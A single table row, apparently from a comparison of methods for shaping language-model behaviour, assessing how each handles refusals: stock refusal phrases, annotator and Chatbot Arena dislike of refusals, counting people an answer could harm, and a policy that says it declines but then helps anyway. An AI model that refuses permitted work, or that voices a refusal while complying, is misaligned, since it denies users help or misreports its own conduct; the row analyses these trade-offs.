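| Refusals | Suitable for a stock phrase that adds nothing, but not for the decision to decline | Depends on the annotators, and Chatbot Arena voters dislike refusals | Incomplete unless it counts people whom the answer could harm | Declining harmful requests keeps its value, but the phrase loses it if the policy then helps anyway |
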